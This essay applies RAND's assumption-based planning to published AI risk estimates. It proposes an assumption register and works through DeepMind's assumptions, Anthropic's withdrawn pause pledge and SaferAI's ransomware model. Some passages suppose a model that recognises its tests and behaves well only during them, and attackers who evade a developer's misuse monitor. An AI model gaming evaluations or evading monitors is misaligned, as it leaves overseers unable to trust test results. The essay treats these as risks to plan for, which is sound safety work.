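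An independent monitor can make the absence of published bad results more informative, provided that it would find and publish such results more often than the developer would. The experts at the workshop thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Some wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge those models with their own information. They also suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a fix. A monitor that depends on the developer for access to the model may still be reluctant to publish bad results, so the signpost's entry should record who grants access and whether they can withdraw it.

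The workshop also considered a neutral body to collect reports. NASA runs one for American aviation, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies hesitated to share safety information directly with regulators. A similar body for AI could collect incidents that no developer would publish alone. It would still receive only what people chose to report, so a fall in reports could mean that AI systems had become safer or that fewer people were willing to come forward.

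## Actions that protect an assumption or prepare for its failure

Planners who notice a signpost still need a way to respond. Dewar and colleagues use the example of a picnic that rain might spoil to show how planners find shaping and hedging actions. The hosts can hedge by clearing a space indoors for the table and chairs, deciding who will carry what, and putting the barbecue under the eaves so the hot dogs stay dry. Carrying the chairs indoors is not a hedging action in RAND's sense, because it can wait until the rain starts.

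If a shaping action could stop the rain, the hosts could think of it knowing only that they want to stay dry. To think of hedges, they have to picture the picnic in the rain and ask what they would wish they had done beforehand.

Planners sometimes want an assumption to fail. Suppose a commander expects the enemy to attack along one route, then finds a plan that would inflict far heavier losses on the enemy along a second route. The commander would now prefer that assumption to be wrong, and can shape events by making the second route look inviting.

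At the Army 21 workshop, participants therefore had to decide whether they liked an imagined future before looking for shaping actions, and they did not always agree easily. They did not like the one in which American long-range weapons no longer worked, and the obvious way to avoid it was to spend enough on research to keep those weapons ahead of enemy defences. Shaping actions were much harder to find for the future in which the Army lost its main role in global stability, because the Army controlled little of what would cause it. The participants still judged that future better than the present. They redesigned the Army around a small force of three to five divisions for fighting abroad, a large reserve for work at home, and active-duty soldiers to train the reserves. Then they looked for actions that would help bring that future about.

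### Picturing the failure

An imagined world needs only enough detail to make the failure vivid to the people planning a response. Engineers who want to make the long-range weapons effective again need to know how the enemy's defences work, but officers who write doctrine mainly need to know that the Army can no longer use the weapons to set up a decisive battle.

Planners then work out how the organisation could operate in that world, and usually find several reasonable responses. Hedging actions are the parts of those responses that the organisation has to carry out today. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that their case for using worlds comes from experience rather than logic. A few leaders could analyse the failed assumption directly, but in RAND's experience a vivid situation and a varied group of people produce better ideas.

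An AI developer might assume that its tests reveal most problems. Its planners could imagine learning in 2028 that a widely used model had recognised the tests and behaved well only during them. They would then want records of what the model had done, an older model to switch customers to, and a list of customers who rely on the model for critical services. The developer can prepare all three now. Planners who asked only how to improve the tests would probably not think of them.

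Planners can't imagine every combination of failures, since ten assumptions that can each fail in one way give 1,023 combinations. Dewar and colleagues advise considering each failure alone unless a particular combination clearly needs attention. They add that business experience suggests more than six imagined worlds are unwieldy and fewer than three show a lack of creativity. If the list is still too long, planners can compare the cost of working out each response with the risk it addresses, and leave some for the next planning cycle.

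Considering failures one at a time seems less suitable for AI, where one development can undermine several assumptions. Faster automation of AI research could leave less time for testing and produce models that are better at recognising tests. Planners would probably learn more from one scenario that includes both failures than from two scenarios with one failure each.

### Shell and the Troll gas field

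Dewar and colleagues take their main business example from Peter Schwartz's 1991 book *The Art of the Long View*. Royal Dutch/Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform to extract natural gas from the Troll field off Norway. The case for building it assumed that gas prices would stay at the level they had held for nearly ten years. European countries had informally agreed to limit the Soviet Union to 35% of their market. If relations improved, they might drop the limit, and cheap Soviet gas could then push prices down and make the platform much less profitable.

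Shell's planners worked out how this might happen in a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union restructured its economy and politics and opened up to the West. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would need to justify loosening control, and could do so by citing Lenin's New Economic Policy of the 1920s. They then identified people who might lead such a movement, including Mikhail Gorbachev and Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985, Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as his chief economic adviser, and the two began to loosen central control.

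Shell considered the scenario plausible enough to take several hedging actions. It worked harder to cut the platform's cost. It also avoided overinvesting in new oil fields or buying other oil companies at high prices, although its competitors were doing so. When oil prices fell, Shell was in a much better position than its competitors, and it bought oil reserves at half the price of six months earlier. It had also begun designing a system for trading oil as a commodity, which normally takes years, and had it running by the time prices collapsed.

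Dewar and colleagues also give an example of shaping, in which Shell began research on a cleaner, high-performance petrol that it could sell at a higher price if the price of oil collapsed. Calling this shaping is debatable because the new petrol would not keep oil prices up. It would protect a different assumption, that Shell could charge a good price for petrol.

This evidence is limited because Schwartz had led Shell's scenario planning in the 1980s and was describing his own department's success. He also gave no details of how Shell responded once the Soviet reforms began, and Dewar and colleagues could only presume that it followed its plan. In 1993, they still expected the 35% limit to fall, so the hedges had proved useful before the event that worried Shell's planners had fully happened. Low prices made the hedges valuable, regardless of why prices were low. AI developers can also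 look for hedges that help whatever the cause of a problem. For instance, the ability to withdraw a model within hours is useful whether the tests missed a dangerous ability or criminals found a way around the safeguards.

### When it is safe to wait

Taking every possible action at once is usually impractical. RAND's warning-time logic tree turns the earlier questions about warning into a procedure for deciding which actions can wait. An action can wait if a warning will leave enough time for it to take effect or, when there will be no warning, if planners could still act quickly enough after the assumption fails. Planners put every other action on a short list for leaders to consider now.

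If we can estimate the times involved, the questions reduce to one comparison. Let L be the time between the warning and the failure, C the time needed to confirm the warning, T the time the action takes to have an effect, and G the time the organisation could safely go without protection after the failure. Waiting is safe if C + T ≤ L + G, where L is zero if there is no warning. This test is slightly more lenient than RAND's tree, in which a warning that is too short always counts in favour of acting now, even if a few unprotected days would do little harm.

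Suppose a developer's risk estimate assumes that its automated monitor catches at least 90% of attempts to use its model for cyberattacks. Testers try to evade the monitor every week. They expect the catch rate to fall gradually as attackers learn, from 95% to 90% over about eight weeks. If the rate falls to 95%, the developer needs one week to confirm the result and another to restrict cybersecurity work to customers it has vetted. Because these steps take two weeks and the decline is expected to take eight, the developer can safely wait until the rate reaches 95% before starting them.

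This holds only if the developer has already built the system for vetting customers. If building it takes six months, the developer should start now to be able to respond quickly later. The answer also applies only to a gradual decline in the monitor's performance. Someone could publish a trick that defeats the monitor overnight, so the developer should go through the questions again for sudden failures.

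Waiting is also unsafe in a second case. Suppose the estimate covers only people who use the model through the developer's website. It then assumes that nobody has stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). A theft might come without warning and go unnoticed for months. Stronger security would take 18 months to put in place and could not recover a stolen copy. The developer should therefore consider improving its security now, which is a shaping action. It could also hedge by agreeing with the government on whom to alert after a theft, and by helping hospitals and power companies fix software flaws faster.

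Participants in RAND's Robot Insurgency crisis exercise also thought that preparation could not wait. They prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

Some actions can do harm if taken too early. Dewar and colleagues suggest that the United States might have encouraged the break-up of the Soviet Union by establishing diplomatic relations with Latvia, but that this might have backfired before serious cracks appeared. A hedge can also undermine a shaping action. Someone facing a wild animal should stand still and look fierce to discourage an attack. Backing away gives them a head start if the animal attacks, but it may also provoke the attack. Planners may need to prepare such a hedge in secret, or wait for a signpost showing that the shaping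 action isn't working.

### RAND's work on AGI

RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight possible futures after the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can. Pavel, Ke and colleagues say they "drew inspiration from" assumption-based planning, but they did not follow its five steps. They reviewed earlier work, drafted scenarios, and revised them after interviewing 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers.

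The scenarios differ in whether one actor or several lead the development of AGI, and in whether AGI empowers the United States, empowers its adversaries, weakens both or never arrives because development stops. Pavel and colleagues discuss the assumptions behind each scenario. In one, several countries develop AGI, and the United States and its allies benefit most. This assumes that the United States keeps its lead in research and talent, and that American organisations adopt AGI fast enough for its benefits to attract further investment. If they adopted it more slowly, the government would have to invest much more itself. The scenario also assumes that technical leadership brings geopolitical advantage. Pavel and colleagues are unsure about this, because a country close behind might gain just as much.

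In assumption-based planning, planners build each world from an assumption that has failed, whereas Pavel and colleagues start with an outcome and ask which assumptions it depends on. They make no policy recommendations, so readers have to find the shaping and hedging actions themselves. A government counting on the coalition scenario could use the other seven as ready-made worlds in which its plan has failed.

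A later RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), comes closer to hedging. Frelinger and Mueller worry about an all-out race driven by the expectation that the first country to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities, but they do not propose a way to win the race or slow it down. They argue that the country should prioritize avoiding disaster on the way to AGI "regardless of the course it takes".

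This strategy hedges across many paths at once, whereas Pavel and colleagues try to tell the paths apart. It suits cases where signposts would come too late or be too ambiguous to act on. It is also partly a shaping action, because a country that could recover from an attack is a less attractive target. Here the hedge supports the shaping action, unlike in the example of backing away from the animal. However, a measure chosen to be useful on every path may be weaker on any particular path than one designed for it.

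### Google DeepMind's stated assumptions

A developer's safety plan suits assumption-based planning better than a forecast does, because it reflects choices about what to work on. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing AGI from causing harm severe enough to affect humanity significantly. They rely on five core assumptions:

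- **Current paradigm:** Developers will keep building the leading AI systems through learning and search, using more computing power, more data and better algorithms.
- **No human ceiling:** AI progress will not stop when it reaches human ability.
- **Uncertain timelines:** Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- **Possible acceleration:** AI that automates research could speed up further AI progress, which would automate still more research.
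- **Approximate continuity:** AI capabilities will not jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually.

The assumptions about timelines and acceleration mostly express uncertainty, so it is hard to say what their failure would look like. They are reasons to hedge. Because AGI could arrive soon, Shah and colleagues want an "anytime" approach, with measures that developers can quickly add to current training methods. This keeps T short in the warning-time comparison. They also suggest using forecasts of when models will reach dangerous thresholds to decide when to prepare safeguards against misuse, which depends on L being long enough.

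Planners who follow RAND's tree would start with the slowest measures, because work on those must begin before any warning. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind instead concentrate on fast measures and leave research that could take many years outside their paper's scope. This is reasonable for measures the company might need by 2030, but someone still has to begin the slow research now if it is to be ready when needed.

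Shah and colleagues consider two ways the paradigm assumption could fail. If progress within the current paradigm slowed drastically, much of their research would become less relevant, but the danger would also shrink, so they describe this as failing "relatively gracefully". If a new paradigm replaced the current one, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and they would have to rethink the whole approach. The next step in RAND's method would be to imagine this second case and look for hedges, such as a small team that studies the safety of rival approaches before any of them is competitive.

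Shah and colleagues' plan probably depends most on the continuity assumption. They plan to test their methods on each generation of models and to leave some risks until there is more evidence about them. If AI went straight from chatbots to systems that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think they would very likely have missed a major problem. They allow for very fast progress in calendar time, provided that capabilities do not jump ahead of the computing power and research effort put into them. A large gain in ability from a small increase in these inputs might therefore be a useful signpost.

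They leave goal drift, in which a model's goals change as it learns during use, for later. In 2025 they judged that models were still too weak at this kind of learning, citing as a test ARC-AGI, a benchmark of puzzles that people find easy and AI systems find hard, and they recommended continued monitoring. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that Anthropic's model of that name had scored 97.5% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. This score is a good reason to reconsider whether the risk can still wait, although it does not show that models' goals drift, and training on similar puzzles could account for part of it.

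Besides the five assumptions, Shah and colleagues mention another, that dangerous capabilities will arise in leading models from centralised developers. This could fail if someone produced such capabilities by combining several components that are each easy to copy. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, because an attacker could rebuild it without them.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

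Some AI developers have published commitments about what they will do when a model becomes dangerously capable. In RAND's terms, the capability threshold is a signpost and the promised safeguards are the planned response. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risks from its own models to acceptable levels whether or not other developers did the same, including by not going ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

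Anthropic removed that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version still has a table that matches capability thresholds with the safeguards Anthropic believes are needed, and it lists the company's own plans separately.

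Anthropic describes the problem as one of collective action. It argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if one paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (also quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

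The old response therefore depended on an assumption about competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, Holden Karnofsky points out that earlier versions already warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. The assumption was explicit, but he concedes that readers could easily think the company had bound itself firmly.

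Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), treats the change as a matter of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. The research centre GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), thinks it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow in practice. It also values the new public reports on risk, though these still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. But it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

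GovAI's worry resembles RAND's example of the wild animal. A public pledge to pause can encourage competitors to make similar pledges, so it is partly a shaping action. Dropping the pledge protects the company if competitors race ahead, but may also make them more likely to do so. The size of this effect depends on how much the pledge influenced competitors, which is hard to measure.

A forecaster who had assumed that a developer would pause would also need to recalculate if the developer withdrew its pledge to do so. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer will have a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. If it does, the risk of a catastrophe from any company's AI is 20% if the developer continues and 2% if it pauses. When the forecaster is 90% sure that it will pause, this scenario adds about 0.4 percentage points to the total risk. If that confidence falls to 30% after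 the pledge is withdrawn, the scenario adds about 1.5 points.

But competitors may be about to build similar models, in which case a pause might reduce the risk only from 20% to 18%. Withdrawing the pledge then raises the contribution only from 1.8 to 1.9 points. Anthropic's argument is strong if these numbers are closer to the truth than the first set, and weak otherwise. A developer can still pause without having promised to, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with some of their training in 2026, so a forecaster should not reduce the chance of a pause to zero.

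### When the forecaster cannot act

AI forecasters usually have no authority over the people who use their estimates, so they can't complete the warning-time tree alone. They may be able to judge how soon an assumption could fail and how visible the failure would be, but only the decision-maker knows how long a response would take. If a signpost gives 12 months' warning, a company that can withdraw a model in a week can wait for the signpost before acting, but the regulator in the earlier example, which needed 27 months, can't.

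Even people in the same room may disagree about how much time they have to act. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of another RAND exercise, Two Moonshots, in which participants played advisers to the American president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Their advice depended on how much time they thought was left, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

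A forecaster can help by stating the definition, the expected warning time and the estimate that would apply if the assumption failed. A regulator who has this information in advance can plan a response without waiting for a new forecast. The forecaster can also promise to take steps within their own power, such as withdrawing the old number and alerting everyone known to rely on it.

Each response in a register should name the person or organisation that would carry it out, and ideally that party should have agreed to do so. If the planned response to a signpost is "governments should restrict access", but no government has the legal power to do that, the entry should record that nobody can currently act. Giving a regulator that power would then be a hedging action, and it probably can't wait for the signpost, because new laws usually take years.

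## A register of assumptions for a published risk probability

The closest thing to a published proposal for a key-assumption register is a short passage in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Jackson and colleagues wrote after a workshop with 22 experts. The workshop discussed how to judge the quality of a risk model. Analysts can check a flood model against flood records, but there are no records of AI catastrophes, and an AI risk model is needed before one happens. Tracking a model's assumptions seemed easier than judging its quality.

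For each parameter in a risk model, the people who maintain it would record the assumptions behind it, the evidence for them and how confident they are. If they heard of a new type of attack, for example, they could check which assumptions it had probably overturned. Jackson and colleagues add that this works only if the maintainers can see the relevant information and somebody has the mandate and resources to act on it. They don't set out a format or mention alternative values, planned responses or owners.

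The participants left open how often to update a model, how detailed it should be, which type of model suits which risk, and what counts as adequate validation. They leaned towards keeping several models of the same risk. Agreement between models with different assumptions is reassuring, and disagreement shows which assumptions matter. A register would help in comparing the models, because two models can look different and still share their most important assumptions.

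### Risk registers and assumptions logs

Many organisations keep a risk register, which lists things that could go wrong, how likely and serious each one is, the precautions against it and the person responsible. An AI developer's risk register might include "criminals use our model to attack small businesses". An assumption register would list what the estimate for that risk depends on, such as "our tests show how much the model helps a criminal". One assumption may support estimates for several risks, so if it fails, the developer needs to know which estimates to recalculate.

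British government analysts keep something closer to an assumption register, called an assumptions log. They usually record each assumption in a model, its source and the quality of the evidence for it, and often how strongly it affects the results. This would cover about half of what assumption-based planning needs, but a log normally doesn't include what would show that an assumption had failed, or what anyone would do about it.

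### What an entry could contain

A register could begin with the estimate, its date, the version of the model that produced it and the decisions that rely on it. Each assumption would then have an entry with eleven fields:

| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| Statement | The assumption, worded so that people can tell whether it has failed |
| Class | Definition, scope, model structure, parameter value, or the step from an observation to a claim |
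| Place in the model | The step or input that the assumption affects |
| Value used | What the current estimate takes the assumption to be |
| Result under the alternative | The estimate after swapping in a reasonable alternative |
| Evidence | The reasons for the assumption, with sources |
| Chance of failure | The probability that it fails by a stated date |
| Signpost | The event, its threshold and who watches for it |
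| Planned response | What will happen if the signpost fires, and who has agreed to do it |
| Owner | The person who keeps the entry up to date and recalculates the estimate |
| Last review | The date when someone last checked the entry |

A sensitivity analysis gives the result under the alternative, and publishing it saves readers from running the model themselves. The chance of failure will often be a rough guess, so a broad band such as 5–25% may be more honest than a single figure. A method for assessing AI risks by Wisakanto and colleagues already uses bands and, according to Jackson and colleagues, documents the assumptions and uncertainty behind each risk level.

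The owner and the monitor will often be different people, and a company that holds the relevant logs may not know that an outside group's estimate depends on them.

### How the cyber-misuse models work

Few published AI risk models show enough of their workings for an outsider to fill in these fields. Among the best for this purpose are a set of cyberattack models led by SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out the general method. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine types of attack, from an amateur who tampers with a company's invoices to a state that spies on a weapons manufacturer. Each model multiplies four factors:

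Annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

One model covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. The attackers are criminal groups of about ten people who break in through a flaw in a public website or device, steal the company's data, encrypt the originals and demand payment. The model's baseline without AI is 10 such groups making 200 attempts each, with a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which comes to $102 million a year.

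Each factor depends on further assumptions. To count the groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 "affiliates", criminals who use ransomware that others develop. They assume that 200 of these are groups of the right size, that 40% of those attack companies of this size, that 40% of the remainder both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. This leaves about nine groups, which they round to ten. Their sources give figures from 30% to 96% for the share that both steal and encrypt data, partly because they measure different things. Murray and colleagues call the evidence unclear and use the most directly usable figure. Using 80% instead would double both the number of groups and the estimated damage.

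They estimate the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack, with the steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking tactics. For example, they put the chance of collecting the data at 90% and of encrypting it successfully at 80%. The damage figure is the sum of $650,000 in recovery costs and about $165,000 in ransom, averaged over all victims because only about 30% pay. As a check, they calculate that the ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransom, which seems plausible next to the $813 million that victims paid worldwide in 2024.

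Next, they estimate how AI changes the factors, using the benchmarks Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which tests AI systems on real software flaws. Experts imagine that a given task from one of these benchmarks is the hardest one an AI system can solve. They then estimate, for example, how likely attackers with that system would be to get into a company's network.

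Nine human experts did this for the small-business model, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, play five invented experts, such as a malware engineer, for all nine models. On the small-business model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and they expected AI to increase the total damage much less than the human experts did.

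The best AI systems of October 2025 increase the expected damage in seven of the nine models and reduce it in the other two. Murray and colleagues think the reductions arise partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to hinder skilled attackers, and partly because those experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and publish them so that other experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

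### Three entries for the ransomware model

Murray and colleagues publish the simulated experts' values for each step of the small-business attack. Multiplying the most likely values gives a success probability of about 11% with the best AI systems of October 2025, up from 6.4% without AI. This is approximate because the researchers' method simulates the whole range of each value. If the other three factors stay the same, the damage rises from $102 million to about $175 million a year. The three entries below concern this $175 million.

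The first assumption is that benchmark scores show how much an AI system helps real attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks fit some factors badly. Neither benchmark has an ideal task for moving from one computer to another inside a company's network. For ransom negotiations, they use Cybench because it includes cryptography tasks, and the quality of the encryption might affect what victims pay.

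Converting a benchmark score into a level of ability is also rough. The best system the researchers knew of had solved five of BountyBench's 47 detection tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The researchers then added up the ranks of all the tasks, starting from the easiest, and could include 14 before the total passed 113. They therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, though it had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

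The second assumption is that errors in the four factors are unrelated. The models account for some dependence between attack steps, because experts estimate each step assuming that the previous one has succeeded, and the link to benchmark scores captures some of what the steps have in common. But if AI turns out to be more useful to criminals than an expert thought, there will probably be more attackers, attempts, successes and damage all at once.

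If all four factors always move together and are equally likely to be 30% above or 30% below their averages, the damage is either about $500 million or about $42 million. The average of these two is $271 million, about 55% more than the $175 million we get by multiplying the four averages.

Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified. They explain that modellers do it because estimating every correlation soon becomes impractical. Five parameters have 10 pairs that could be correlated, and ten have 45. A companion paper from the SaferAI project, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), calls for "dependency-aware quantitative estimation". A simple version would add one shared factor, the usefulness of AI to criminals, that affects all the other parameters.

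The third assumption is that defenders do not adapt. Murray and colleagues leave out new defences because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, though they say the models could include new defences later. If companies used AI to find and fix flaws sooner, and this halved the attackers' chance of getting in, the damage would fall to about $88 million. That is less than the $102 million without AI, so whether AI makes this type of attack worse depends on this assumption.

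| Field | Benchmarks | Related errors | Defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Benchmark scores show how much AI helps real attackers | Errors in the four factors are unrelated | Companies don't improve their defences in response to AI |
| Class | Step from an observation to a claim | Model structure | Scope |
| Place in the model | Every factor that experts tie to a benchmark | The step that combines the factors | Mainly the probability of success |
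| Value used | 11% chance of success | No correlation | No change in defences |
| Result under the alternative | $102m if AI gives no real help | $271m if all errors go the same way | $88m if the chance of getting in halves |
| Evidence | Estimates by simulated experts; benchmarks fit some steps badly | Attack steps partly linked through the benchmarks | Attackers expected to adopt AI first |
| Chance of failure by end of 2027 | 25% | Already false to some extent | 60% |
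| Signpost | In a controlled study, attackers with AI succeed less than 1.2 times as often as those without; an outside testing group runs it | New data move three or more factors by over 20% in the same direction; the modelling team checks | Small businesses fix serious flaws in half the time they took in 2025; an insurer tracks this |
| Planned response | Replace the benchmark link with the study's result | Add a shared factor now | Recalculate, and publish both figures |
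| Owner | Modelling team | Modelling team | Modelling team |
| Last review | October 2025 | October 2025 | October 2025 |

The statements, places and evidence come from Murray and colleagues, though they don't present them in this form. The values and alternative results are calculations from their figures and the examples above. The chances of failure, signposts, responses and owners are invented, and the review date is the month of the researchers' last simulations.

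The table shows two problems that a list of limitations would not. The second assumption is already partly false, so the modellers should correct the model now rather than wait for a signpost. All three entries are also overdue for review, because the workshop's participants thought that the release of a much more capable AI model should prompt an update, and developers have released several since October 2025.

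The register could include, among many others, the risk models' assumption that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system. If its safeguards stopped half of them from getting any help, about half of the increase in damage would disappear. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets past the safeguards, but they leave this out for now because even the leading AI models are still easy enough to trick.

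### Wording the headline

Murray and colleagues want their method to let people say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if an AI model scores above a certain level. Readers could misunderstand such a claim in two ways.

The 90% reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors in the model, so it doesn't include the chance that the benchmarks are misleading or that defenders adapt. Readers could mistakenly take it to cover everything that might go wrong.

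They could also take "expected annual damage" to mean the damage in a typical year. If there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that costs $100 billion, the expected damage is $1 billion a year, but most years have no damage. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't estimate rare, extreme outcomes separately, and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that damage will exceed some amount.

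A headline for the ransomware example could read:

> If criminals had free use of the best AI systems of October 2025, this type of attack on small businesses would cause about $175 million of damage a year, up from $102 million without AI. This assumes that businesses do not improve their defences. If better defences halved attackers' chance of getting in, the damage would be about $88 million. These figures exclude other types of attack.

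The same approach works for a probability. In the earlier example, a developer estimated a 2% risk on the assumption that its tests had revealed everything its model could do. It could write "The risk is 2% if our tests revealed everything the model can do, and 20% if they did not. We think there is a 15% chance that they did not." Other people will probably quote only the first number, so the main condition should be in the same sentence as that number.

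The headline should also state whether the number is a lower bound, a best guess or an upper bound. Jackson and colleagues point out that many current models give lower bounds because they cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm. A lower bound is useful for comparing two precautions, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release.

### When there is only a survey number

An analyst can learn much less from a survey about the assumptions behind a probability. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or similar disempowerment, each with their own assumptions about how AI would develop and how governments would respond. The survey organisers can make a register for the survey itself, with entries for the question's wording, the definition of the outcome, the choice of respondents and the use of a median or a mean, but they can list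 the assumptions behind the answers only if they ask respondents for them.

Survey organizers could ask each respondent to name the assumption that matters most to their answer, and what their answer would be if that assumption proved false. Suppose 60 of 100 respondents expect slow progress and put the risk at 2%, while 40 expect AI to automate AI research and put it at 20%. The mean is 9.2%. If automation then stalls, the 40 may still be more worried than the others for different reasons, so dropping them and reporting 2% could understate the group's estimate. If they said they would move to 6%, the new mean is 3.6%. The median is 2% before and after, so anyone who tracked only the median would miss the change.

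Expert panels can also go wrong by combining answers that rest on different assumptions. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate small parts of a model may each imagine a different route to harm, so the combined result may not describe any coherent scenario. For example, one expert might expect 40 amateur attackers with a 2% chance of success each, and another might expect 10 skilled attackers with a 20% chance. If each attacker tries once, the first expert expects 0.8 successful attacks and the second expects 2. Averaging their inputs before multiplying gives 25 attackers with an 11% chance, or 2.75 successful attacks, more than either expert expects.

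The cyber models avoid this by taking all the factors from one expert at a time and then combining the results. Survey organisers can let other researchers do the same by publishing each respondent's answers together, without names.

Asking for reasons also helps. In the ransomware study, one expert's value for attackers with AI was only a third of their value for attackers without it, apparently because they had overlooked the second figure. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however hard. The researchers noticed because they had a baseline and several answers from each person. Organisers of a single-question survey have little chance of catching such mistakes.

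### What the European code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for something fairly close to a register. Developers that sign up to its safety chapter write a report for the EU's AI Office on each of their most advanced models. In it, they explain why they consider the model's risks acceptable and describe the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. They are supposed to update the report if one of these conditions occurs.

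In RAND's terms, these conditions are the failures of load-bearing and vulnerable assumptions, and the duty to update is a planned response. The requirement is more useful when the conditions are specific. "A significant change in the model's capabilities" could mean almost anything, whereas "an outside group shows that the model can break into a typical small company's network without help" is an event people can look for. The code does not ask developers to publish their full reports, so outsiders may not be able to judge how specific the conditions are.

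California's SB 53, a law passed in 2025, could lead to more public examples. Jackson and colleagues describe it as requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish risk assessments for catastrophes, such as events that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer could attach a register to each assessment.

### Leaving out the awkward assumptions

Whoever publishes a risk estimate has reasons to leave some assumptions off the register. An AI developer that wants to release a model will readily admit that its estimate ignores improvements in companies' defences, because including them would lower the estimated risk. It will be less willing to admit that the benchmarks may understate what the model can do.

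Readers can therefore check which way the estimate would move if each assumption failed. If every failure on a developer's list would lower the estimate, the developer has probably left out assumptions whose failure would raise it. Murray and colleagues' list of limitations does well on this check. Their models may overstate the risk because, for example, they leave out new defences and working safeguards. They may also understate it, for example because the simulated experts were cautious, the benchmark results were already out of date, and the models leave out completely new types of attack.

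Outside review is the usual remedy, and Murray and colleagues ran a small test of it. They sent a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after secretly falsifying three of them and the reasons given for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test had only one reviewer, who was working in his own field, and the errors were in numbers he could see, which are easier to spot than a missing assumption. Murray and colleagues also worry that reviewers who receive a finished model may stay too close to its values. Developers could address this by asking reviewers to write their own list of assumptions before seeing the developer's.

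Reviewers also need to be independent of the developer. Jackson and colleagues suggest further research on assigning evaluators to developers at random and on giving evaluators an adversarial role.

Security is a more respectable reason for developers to withhold assumptions, because a detailed register could show attackers which step of an attack is hardest and what would make it easier. Workshop participants proposed tiered disclosure, in which developers would share general findings widely but give detailed scenarios and parameters only to trusted technical bodies. The level of detail could depend on the recipient's security clearance or legal role. Participants also thought that a model's structure is often more useful to others than its exact values, which may be more sensitive and apply less well elsewhere.

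For a register, this suggests publishing each assumption, its class, its place in the model, whether its failure would raise or lower the estimate, and when it was last reviewed. A regulator or outside evaluator would see the rest. Models of common crimes need less secrecy. Murray and colleagues published their whole baseline model for small-business ransomware, and most of its numbers came from public reports.

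A register can also create legal risk. If a developer records that it has no response to a likely failure, the entry is a written admission, and the developer's lawyers may advise deleting it. The workshop suggested legal protection for organisations that disclose a risk before they have a fix, which would make such entries safer to write. The protection should probably cover only the disclosure. If it also covered a developer that saw one of its own signposts triggered and did nothing, developers could use the register to avoid responsibility.

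Some participants wanted a central body to compare independent risk models, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate research. Such a body could ask every modelling group for its assumptions in the same format and notice when one group omits something that the others list. Jackson and colleagues caution that the climate panel's consensus process has exposed it to pressure from governments, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. They expect AI developers to exert similar pressure. A small expert body might work faster but find it harder to win trust or get access to information.

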